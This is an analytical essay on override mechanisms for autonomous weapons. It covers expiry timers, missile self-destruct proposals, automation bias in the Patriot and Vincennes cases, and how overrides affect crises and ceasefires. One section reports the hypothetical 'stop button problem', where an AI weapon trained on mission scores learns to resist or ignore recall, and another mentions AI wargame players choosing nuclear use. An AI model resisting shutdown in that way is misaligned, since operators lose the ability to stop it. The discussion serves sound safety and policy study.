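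An expiry time puts an upper bound on the stop time. If the submersible's attack function had switched itself off after four days without contact, the submersible would have sunk one ship instead of three, even though no stop order reached it. But to stay armed on a month-long patrol, it would have to make contact every four days and risk detection each time, and an enemy could disarm it by blocking its communications for that long. The navy chooses the number of days by weighing how long it wants the weapon to fight alone against how long it could tolerate mistaken attacks.

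An area limit works only if the weapon can determine its position, which is difficult when satellite navigation fails. Engineers who test missiles face a related problem, since they must keep a missile that strays off course from hitting a town. Normally someone on the ground sends the command to destroy it. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* describes the navy's interest in onboard equipment that would destroy the missile without a signal from outside.

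Controlling a weapon's surroundings does less to manage a crisis than to protect civilians. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of using a weapon only where no civilians are present. A patrol far out at sea meets that condition but could still sink an enemy warship during a crisis. Scharre makes the same point about drones patrolling in a period of tension, whose software can identify a target correctly and still start a fight that nobody ordered. An expiry time does not prevent such a mistake either, although it does stop the mistake from continuing.

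### False stop orders

An enemy has a reason to attack any channel that lets a government stop its own weapons. The enemy may block the channel so that a stop order never arrives, or send a fake order that stops the weapons. Encryption and secret codes make orders very difficult to fake, but they don't prevent blocking, and they fail if somebody steals the codes.

The two dangers call for opposite lost-link defaults. If the weapon stops when it loses contact, an enemy can stop it by blocking the channel, without the codes. If it carries on, the enemy gains less from blocking, but the weapon's own government loses control of it. In a crisis, a navy might prefer drones that stop too easily, because a missed patrol does less harm than an unplanned war. Once the war has begun, it would probably prefer drones that carry on.

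### Destroying nuclear missiles after launch

Governments have faced this choice before, when deciding whether to equip nuclear missiles with a means of destroying them in flight. Test missiles usually carried explosives that an officer could set off by remote control if the missile went off course. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American land-based missiles, refused to put the same equipment on missiles that were ready for war. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024), drawing on the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, reports that the command feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in the air.

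In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a nuclear weapon launched by accident or without authorization. Frankel, a physicist, pointed out in 1990 that the United States had built no means of keeping this promise once a missile was in the air. He searched military and company archives and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of a way to do this.

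Frankel's own proposal follows much the same chain as a stop order to a drone. Satellites and sensors near the silos detect the launch, the information goes to a control centre, someone with authority decides, and satellites relay a code to the missile. He would also tell the country under threat, a step that other overrides often lack. Disarming the warhead silently would be the cheapest method, but the target country would see a missile still approaching and might retaliate. He therefore wanted the missile destroyed in a way that the country's radars or satellites could observe, and the country told the missile's exact time, position and path.

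He took the fear of sabotage seriously. A missile that accepts only a few attempts at a long random code is practically safe from guessing, and storing the codes in separate places limits what one spy could steal. He conceded that no such measure eliminates the risk of espionage, so he proposed a second code that would permanently switch off the destruction mechanism once leaders had irrevocably decided on nuclear war. The mechanism would remain active in peacetime and in a crisis, when an unauthorised launch is the greater worry.

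That solution suits a missile that arrives within half an hour. It would suit drones or submersibles much less well, because they may patrol for weeks, and a government that permanently disabled their override at the start of a war could not call them off at the end.

Frankel also met resistance from retired submarine commanders, who disliked the idea mainly because it would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. Another objection is that leaders might launch more readily if they could still change their minds. Frankel reckoned that being able to destroy a weapon after launch would give them about 20 more minutes to work out whether a reported attack was real, which would make a launch on warning more believable as a deterrent. It might also tempt a president to launch as a bluff, though Frankel thought the history of the previous forty years made this unrealistic.

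The proposal to fit nuclear missiles with self-destruct devices has returned several times. Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, reports that the former US senator Sam Nunn wanted the nuclear powers to install them because he considered them a cheaper and more effective protection against accidental or unauthorised launches than missile defence. Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, the head of a technology company, argue that modern encryption has made the old fear of sabotage obsolete and that the new American Sentinel missile should have a way to abort its flight. The signal could reach the missile during most of its flight, but not during the short period when hot gas around the re-entering warhead blocks radio waves.

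The Congressional Research Service wrote in May 2026 that no one can recall or destroy an American land-based or submarine-launched nuclear missile after launch. Bombers can turn back, but only until they release their weapons.

The fear of a false stop signal, which prevailed here, should weigh less against an override on drones. A country that loses its whole nuclear force to such a signal may lose its protection against a nuclear attack, while losing a dozen drones is a much smaller loss. Many drones also need a radio link for other purposes, so a stop order gives an enemy little new to attack. The argument for an override is weaker for a military that relies on thousands of identical drones for its defence and stops them all with the same code.

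### Could a weapon resist being stopped?

So far, the order has failed because it came too late or never arrived. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) argue that a weapon might also receive the order and resist it, a failure they call the "stop button problem". In their hypothetical scenario, commanders try to recall an autonomous unit as a confrontation calms down. The unit's objective is to "defend at all costs", so it treats the recall as contrary to that objective and stays where it is.

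Software can learn to resist a stop order without malice or fear. Engineers can train it by trial and error, scoring it on how well it completes a mission. A run that ends early because somebody pressed stop scores badly. If the software has any way to avoid or ignore the stop, training may therefore reinforce that behaviour, unless the engineers also score it for stopping when told.

This reasoning applies poorly to the weapons described so far. A Phalanx has no mission score that a shutdown could lower. Software that only labels pictures of ships learns from whether its labels are right, and switching it off afterwards does not change whether they were. Colijn and Podar offer no case of a fielded weapon that resisted a stop order. Their argument applies better to future weapons that learn to plan whole missions, especially if the planning software weighs the stop order against other inputs.

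Engineers can reduce the danger by keeping the stop outside that software, for instance with a separate circuit that cuts power to the firing mechanism whatever the planner calculates. But the circuit stops only the drone it is on. If the planning software treats a stopped drone as a loss, it may send another to finish the attack, even if it never learned to resist stop orders.

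## Whether people can judge in time when to intervene

Even a working override switch won't stop a mistaken attack if the operator sees no reason to use it. Suppose one of the twelve drones signals that it will fire at a missile boat in twenty seconds. The operator has to decide in that time whether the software is right, and may let a mistaken attack proceed or stop a correct one. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-assisted targeting, partly because such targeting leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

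### Why supervisors miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An operator may follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. With an override switch, both errors look the same because in each case the operator does nothing and the attack goes ahead.

Better software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has watched the drones classify 500 vessels correctly has learned that checking the next one is probably unnecessary.

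Operators' attention also fades over long periods of monitoring. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with the Patriot air-defence system. After Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a general asked how to keep them vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can expect sustained vigilance from people who watch a machine that is nearly always right. Automation leaves them less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch.

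When something goes wrong, people who have been watching a machine are slower to notice and to take the right action than people who have been controlling it. They first have to work out which ships and aircraft are nearby, which are friendly and what the machine has already done. This adds to the stop time. Hawley bases this claim on earlier research and his own experience, and gives no figure in seconds for the delay.

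On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets over the Red Sea within about a minute. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. Unlike a lone drone operator, the captain had a room of people to help him. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators concluded he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

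### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight. One of the system's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistaken identity is more likely, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

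Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot battery's crew saw a symbol on their radar screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply because the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The Patriot software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met them.

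The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a later American report, puts it at less than ten seconds. The board had American witness statements, but even a minute left the crew little time to look for other evidence. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

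Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the aircraft had been a real missile, waiting might have killed the Patriot crew. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. A better override switch would not have helped them, because they had no reason to hold their fire.

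Commanders then tried to add a second check before firing. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Later, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's own seeker guided it to a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

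The standby order was a form of deactivation, and it failed because a single command both prepared the launchers and released them to fire. An abort was still possible after launch, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting. Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft, and people who believe they are shooting at a ballistic missile have no reason to abort.

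Most of the time, trusting the software was right. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in thirty days, eight of them successful and one probably so. Adding the two friendly aircraft gives eleven engagements:

share of engagements that were mistaken = mistaken ÷ (mistaken + correct) = 2 ÷ (2 + 9) ≈ 18 per cent

A crew that always trusted the screen would have been right nine times out of eleven. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, with only one mistaken engagement for every 20,500.

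In a crisis, a much larger share of the same software's engagements could be mistaken. With as many friendly flights but only one real missile, two of the three engagements would be mistaken, and with no real missile, all of them would be. This comparison is rough because it leaves out any false alarms that crews dismissed, but it suggests that a habit of trusting the screen, learned in wartime, would be dangerous in a crisis.

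After the second accident, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, but no further ballistic missiles came, and Hawley notes that such attacks often leave too little time to ask permission. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers' skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for twelve years. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the software's classifications. The British recommended checking each aircraft's identification equipment by radio after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

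These changes did not solve the problem. When the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the faults, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often, according to Hawley's 2007 report. He also found that the crews had not been trained adequately for the test, so the result does not show what well-trained crews could have done with the software. Ten years later, he wrote that training was still too short and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

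### USS Vincennes and Stanislav Petrov

People can also misread a machine that is working properly. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the crew misinterpreted data from the ship's Aegis defence system and concluded that a fighter was descending towards them. The captain ordered the launch of two missiles. The ship had been fighting Iranian patrol boats, and the admiral who led the inquiry thought stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

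Writers have used the case to support opposite arguments. Kania (2018) writes in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. Unlike both accounts, the inquiry found that Aegis supplied correct measurements and that people drew the wrong conclusion from them. An override would have made no difference, because the missiles already required a human order to launch. The case is still a warning about overrides, since a supervisor under the same stress could misread the same screen and let an attack go ahead.

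Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a missile warning in 1983, had a reason for doubt that was independent of the machine. Kania explains that he expected a real American attack to involve a massive salvo, but the screen showed only a few missiles. The computer had rated its data as highly reliable, according to the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, an article by a law professor and a law student. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable knowledge that would have led them to doubt their screen. The operator of the island drones would have such knowledge if, for instance, naval intelligence had reported that morning that all the rival's missile boats were in port.

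Petrov was partly guessing, and his reasoning would have misled him if a real attack had begun with only a few missiles. We remember him because he was right, so we cannot infer from his case how often other officers would be right. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position who was overconfident in an AI system would be less likely to suspect an error.

### Experiments on automation bias

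Experiments can measure how often people defer to a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

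People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people too trusting, but these figures include good advice as well as bad. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, little better than guessing, so relying on advice was not necessarily a mistake.

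Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. For trials where the advice was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

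The cadets did much better, but their training may not be the only reason. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and knew more about AI. The model adjusts for both differences, but not for the three years between the surveys or for other ways in which people who choose an army career differ from the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. They treat this as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine too much, but the figures probably overstate it. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about four in nine of these came with AI advice. That makes roughly 524 trials, close to the 516 the study reports, so the count apparently includes trials in which the advice confirmed a cadet's first answer and there was no reason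 to change it. The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI.

A weapon's supervisor would have a harder task and might well miss more than 8 per cent of the machine's mistakes. The participants chose an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a supervisor usually sees the machine's label first and may never form an independent opinion. The cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, which is too short to show how hours of monitoring affect attention. The experiment also could not test whether people notice a problem when the machine gives no warning.

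### Stopping a correct attack

Some experts trust machines too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Additional information about the context of a case did improve their performance. Radiology differs from missile defence, but a naval officer could make the same error and veto a shot at a real incoming missile, which might then sink the ship.

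Fear of blame may influence the decision to intervene as much as the evidence does. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An operator can blame the software for a mistaken attack they let proceed, but not for a correct attack they stopped. The Lieber Institute article predicts that people will become more reluctant to overrule autonomous weapons as the weapons become more accurate.

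The article proposes that nobody should be held responsible for an intervention that was justifiable in the circumstances, however badly it turned out, but that anyone who wrongly prevents a weapon from working properly, or makes it act unlawfully, should be held individually responsible. That risk could discourage the interventions the proposal is meant to encourage, because an operator with twenty seconds to decide can't know what a court will later consider justifiable. Altmann and Sauer's "glass boxes" would help investigators judge the decision by what the operator knew at the time.

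The accidents offer little guidance on how armed forces would apply such a rule, because nobody in them stopped a correct attack. The Navy disciplined nobody after the Vincennes disaster, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The memorandum approving the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) called for the withdrawal of an administrative censure. In the F/A-18 case, the Army board wanted to reprimand an officer for failing to stop an attack. The dead pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible, according to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database.

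A government could reduce the uncertainty by telling operators in advance which error it prefers. In a crisis, it might promise to defend anyone who vetoes a shot in good faith, and withdraw the promise if war breaks out.

### Better screens, more training and fewer weapons

Supporters of human supervision can reply that these failures come from bad design and poor preparation, which armed forces can correct. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that controls and displays can keep people in command of a weapon if they are easy to use and operators are properly trained. The F/A-18 accident suggests using separate commands to prepare a launcher and to let it fire. Displays could also show operators a target's speed, height and camera image before the software's label, so that they form their own opinion first.

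It is unknown how much such changes would help. After the Vincennes disaster, the Pentagon planned to modify the displays that show critical information about approaching targets. Thirty-six years later, the sailors on watch aboard the Gettysburg did not clearly understand which of their identification functions were working, and relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI system's reasoning create new complications. An operator with twenty seconds may not have time to read an explanation, let alone judge whether it is true.

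Training has better evidence behind it, since the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Hawley recommends long practice with difficult cases instead of the "rote drills" that the Army's own inquiry criticised. But the extreme situations in which people most need to step in are hard to simulate. Crews also need to practise together. The defence publisher Janes reported that the Navy partly blamed the Gettysburg accident on too little training with the rest of its carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship. Forceful backup means that a junior sailor who sees a friendly jet on the screen keeps telling the captain until he listens.

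The case for giving each supervisor fewer weapons is based more on arithmetic than on experiments. If checking a target takes 15 seconds and each drone gives 20 seconds' warning, one operator can check one target in time. If two drones signal at once, one operator would need 30 seconds to check both targets, but two operators could check them in time. Extra operators do not lengthen the warning each drone gives, however, and they do not help if every screen shows the same false label. A crew can also misjudge a single target, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did.

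## How an override helps to contain a crisis and end the shooting

If a supervisor misses a mistake and a drone attacks, the override may still prevent a second attack. Suppose one of the twelve drones around the disputed island has sunk a coastguard vessel. The rival government has to decide whether a war has begun, and it will judge partly by what the other eleven drones do next.

### A pause after the first clash

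If the navy orders the drones to stop firing within a minute, the rival sees one sinking and no further attacks, and ministers on both sides have time to talk. If the drones keep firing, each attack looks like more evidence of a deliberate campaign, and the rival's commanders will press for permission to shoot back.

A human captain might have paused without an order. *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), by Horowitz and Scharre, points out that soldiers can follow guidance as broad as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Software that labels ships and picks targets applies its rules even when they no longer make sense, so a person has to order it to pause.

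The side that was attacked must also hold back. In October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers favoured destroying a missile site if an American spy plane was shot down over Cuba. When Soviet officers shot one down, Kennedy waited, and the crisis ended the next day. An override on the Soviet missiles could not have guaranteed his restraint, but it could have helped prevent the loss of a second aircraft, which might have made waiting much harder.

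A pause is risky because drones that hold their fire are easier to destroy. In his 2020 article, Leys argues that a swarm can often accept this risk. He imagines a swarm patrolling a disputed border when a missile battery's radar locks on to it. The software calculates that the missile would destroy 5 to 10 per cent of the drones. Under the rule he proposes, the drones could dodge but could not shoot back until the missile had exploded. The rest of the swarm would keep working, nobody would have died, and the swarm's commanders would have had a little longer to intervene.

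If the navy at the island lost one drone in twelve, that would be about 8 per cent, within the range Leys has in mind. But he makes an exception for attacks that threaten human life, so drones escorting a crewed ship could still fire first, and a mistake could start the shooting.

### Keeping a local incident local

In one scenario from Leys's 2018 article, China declares an air defence zone over contested islands. The United States rejects the zone and flies patrols through it. A Chinese drone comes dangerously close to an American F-35 fighter and its four autonomous wingmen. One wingman's software classifies the drone as a danger to the pilot. The drone is too close to shoot, so the wingman rams it. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more uncrewed patrols.

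Leys expects less pressure to escalate than if a pilot had died. He compares the American outcry when Iran detained ten US Navy personnel in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a Navy underwater drone that December. The two incidents differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. He also warns that leaders who need not worry about pilots may order patrols they would otherwise avoid. He concludes that autonomous weapons may make such crises more likely but less dangerous.

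An operator would probably have had no time to veto the ramming, but afterwards the United States could recall the three remaining wingmen and deactivate the ramming function on others. In the scenario, both governments add patrols instead. An override can help keep an incident small only if the government wants to do so.

An override could also keep a clash from spreading. If the navy's drones share a list of hostile vessels, a clash at the island could lead drones hundreds of kilometres away to treat the rival's ships as targets. The navy could switch off the attack function on all its drones except those at the island, which could still defend themselves.

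### When an accident offers a way out

A malfunction can also help leaders end a crisis. In another scenario, Leys imagines a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shooting down a Turkish military jet carrying several prominent politicians in Turkey's airspace. Russia says it does not know why the battery fired and suspects the targeting software, but nobody can check this. Turkey demands military action from the United States, its NATO ally, and American public opinion supports Turkey.

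Washington does not want to fight Russia. Leys writes that "if there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb". Washington can accept the explanation, whether or not it is true, and call for inspections of the battery or a withdrawal of air defences from the area.

International law might support the same way out. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In his 2020 article, Leys notes that the International Court of Justice has distinguished between sending fighters and supplying weapons, and has been reluctant to treat damage from naval mines as an armed attack. An attack that no person ordered might likewise make the weapon's owner responsible for the damage without giving the victim a right to strike back. Leys acknowledges that judges may not apply these distinctions so rigidly. A government could use this argument if it wants peace, but the argument would do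 little to restrain one that wants to retaliate.

Leaders may retaliate anyway, because they hold the weapon's owner responsible or because they fear looking weak. A government could also abuse the explanation by attacking on purpose and blaming the software. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lying becomes easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still without agreed rules of conduct.

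A known override could weaken the excuse. If Turkey knows that the Russian crew could have stopped the missile, it will ask why they didn't. No experiment appears to have tested how leaders or the public would react, so what follows is reasoning rather than evidence.

The longer the attack lasts, the harder it is for the crew to explain why they did not stop it. If the battery fires one missile that hits the jet twenty seconds later, the crew can plausibly say that they did not understand what was happening in time to intervene. If it shoots down four aircraft over ten minutes, that explanation does not account for the later ones, and Turkey will conclude either that the crew approved or that nobody was watching. Turkey will also have to guess how quickly the crew could have acted, and may blame Russia for attacks that the override was too slow to prevent.

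But using the override can make the excuse more believable. Russia could switch off every battery of that type along the border until investigators finish. This would expose its forces to Turkish aircraft, a risk it would be unlikely to take if it were planning more attacks. Without an override, Russia could only ask Turkey to believe it. A government known to have an override is therefore better off than one without it if it stops its weapons quickly, but worse off if it hesitates.

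### Why coercion needs an assurance

Governments often use or threaten force to make an opponent do something. According to Leys, Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between armed opponents, observed that this requires believable assurances as well as believable threats. An assurance is a promise that force will stop, or not be used, if the other side complies. A guard who shouts "stop or I'll shoot" gives an intruder no reason to stop if the intruder expects to be shot anyway.

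Suppose the government is using its drones to force its rival off the disputed island. The rival does better by leaving if:

cost of leaving < (chance of attacks if it stays − chance of attacks if it leaves) × harm from the attacks

In an invented example, the rival would lose ten ships if the attacks continued, and giving up the island would be as bad as losing five. The rival believes the attacks are 90 per cent likely to continue if it stays and 10 per cent likely if it leaves. Leaving would save it eight ships on average, which outweighs the loss of the island.

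Now suppose the drones are hard to recall, and the chance of attacks after a withdrawal rises to 60 per cent. Withdrawing would save only three ships, so the rival stays. The threat is as strong as before, but the assurance has become too weak. Giving up the override might make the threat more believable, but the rival could then not stop the attacks by complying.

### The submersibles that miss a ceasefire

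In Leys's scenario, American submersibles lose contact and miss a ceasefire, which could break up peace talks. The fighting begins when an American autonomous aircraft identifies a Chinese air-defence radar as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines, along with any record of why they acted as they did.

The United Nations later arranges the ceasefire so that the two sides can negotiate. When a submersible sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca, American officials have to admit that they cannot call off the other submersibles until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

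China has reason to leave the ceasefire whether or not it believes the Americans. If they are lying, the ceasefire was a trick, and if they are telling the truth, they cannot keep their promise and China may lose more ships. The malfunction in the Syrian scenario offered a way out of the crisis because it might have been a single event, but here the problem that caused one sinking could cause another. Beijing also learns from the admission how badly it has damaged American communications.

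China's reaction is an assumption, however. A government that badly needed peace might keep its ships in port and go on talking. The United States could also have warned China before the ceasefire that some weapons were out of contact. It would have had to reveal roughly where they were searching for targets, but China could then have sent its ships elsewhere.

In his 2020 article, Leys proposes a backup for such cases. Very low frequency radio carries little data, but it might be enough to notify submersibles whether the war is still on. Once they received a signal that it was over, they could fire only at a ship that posed an immediate threat. If this link failed as well, they would switch to the same defensive setting once a fixed period, such as 72 hours, had passed without confirmation that the fighting continued.

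Like any expiry time, a 72-hour timer would have deprived the United States of much of the submersibles' hunting time, but it would probably have saved the cruiser. With it, negotiators could also have promised that the submersibles would stop hunting within three days of the ceasefire, even if no order reached them. The promise would still depend on the software, which might classify an approaching warship as an immediate threat.

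### New Orleans and the Japanese holdouts

Leys calls this the "Battle of New Orleans" problem. British and American diplomats signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814, but the news took weeks to cross the Atlantic. Before it arrived, British troops attacked Andrew Jackson's army near New Orleans on 8 January 1815, and about 2,000 of them were killed, wounded or captured. The treaty ended hostilities only once both governments had ratified it, which the United States did in February, so the two countries were still at war during the battle, although Leys describes it as taking place in peacetime.

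The treaty allowed for the time that orders took to reach ships at sea. Ships could keep any vessel they captured off much of the North American coast within 12 days of ratification, or in the most distant seas within 120 days, but had to return any they captured later. Governments could write similar grace periods into a modern ceasefire for weapons that are out of contact. But the treaty's remedy was to return captured ships, and nothing comparable can be done for a crew killed when their ship is sunk.

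After Japan surrendered in 1945, some of its soldiers on remote Pacific islands fought on because they had not heard the news or did not believe it. Hiroo Onoda held out in the Philippines until 1974. He dismissed leaflets about the surrender as enemy tricks and gave up only when his former commander came to the island and relieved him of duty. A drone with very strict checks on incoming orders would likewise reject genuine messages along with false ones.

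Leys argues that Japan's assurance of peace remained believable because the holdouts were essentially harmless. Although Onoda's group killed islanders, a few men with rifles could not threaten the American fleet, whereas an autonomous submersible could.

These cases show that the problem is older than autonomous weapons, as CNAS also notes. Neither war started again, so late attacks do not always destroy a peace. But Japan had already surrendered, and Britain and the United States had agreed on full terms. A mid-war ceasefire that leaves the main issues unsettled is probably more fragile.

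### RAND's wargame

Researchers can watch people make such decisions in a wargame. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, describes one set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves.

China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system, but the carrier was not modern enough for this to matter much. While China watched, Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their warships' missile defences set to fully autonomous.

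China next followed its AI system's instructions to blockade a single Japanese port with a single destroyer. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their autonomous aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.

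China retaliated with a large missile attack that damaged the Japanese and American fleets and killed or injured people aboard. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. If the game had continued, the American side would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, meaning that the conflict grew through acts no leader intended as escalation. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation emphasises two other causes: the meaning of the machines' actions was unclear, and attacking uncrewed targets seemed like a small step. China may have thought that shooting down uncrewed aircraft carried little risk, but the exchange ended with the deaths of submariners.

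China could have used an override to call off its forces after the cargo ship sank, before anyone had died. But it wanted the blockade to continue, and Japan and the United States sank the submarine because they had decided China's behaviour was unacceptable. Better control of the machines would not have settled that dispute.

RAND found escalation less likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, as on the Japanese and American side. The risk of escalation was greatest when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, an arrangement closer to China's. But the more cautious side lost the initiative and withdrew. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. A government that pauses its drones therefore cannot rely on an opponent's software to recognise the pause.

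The game is weak evidence about overrides because it did not compare the same crisis with and without an override. RAND calls its study exploratory. League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that most wargames have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that games give players a strong bias towards action. A real government may decide to do nothing for a week, but players who have gathered for a game are less likely to.

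The two researchers, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also ran a game in which AI systems played two fictional nuclear powers in a border crisis. The players avoided war in the first two versions. In the third, the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times, and the game tested AI decision-makers instead of weapons with overrides. But it suggests that the goals players are given can affect the outcome. In RAND's game, China set out to impose its will, so the result might have been different if it had sought a compromise.

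### What the opponent can see

A pause calms an opponent only if the opponent notices it and expects it to last. An override is as hard to observe from outside as a weapon's autonomy, so an opponent cannot tell whether the override works or whether anyone is monitoring the weapon. Players in RAND's wargame used different autonomy settings to signal resolve, but it is unclear whether the Chinese side understood this when it watched the exercises around the Senkakus.

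A navy could demonstrate its override by recalling its drones while the rival watches on radar. This would show only that the drones turned back once, without jamming, and they might have been following a timetable rather than obeying an order. Letting the rival inspect the control system would be more convincing, but could help it to block or imitate stop orders.

CNAS discusses marking autonomous weapons with paint, lights or radio signals. Fighter pilots sometimes tilt a wing to show that they are carrying missiles, which the other side can then see. But a light that means "a human can stop this drone" is easy to fake. Operators have also misunderstood the settings of their own machines, so foreign sailors may well misread a light. CNAS warns that a signal people trust but misunderstand can be at least as dangerous as no signal.

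It is easier to check what a weapon does, such as whether a drone keeps its distance, holds its fire and turns back.

### Hotlines, notices and an incidents agreement

After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union looked for better ways to explain themselves to each other. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, they restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between ships, arranged ways to signal the presence of submarines, and agreed to consult regularly. Horowitz thinks this agreement slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

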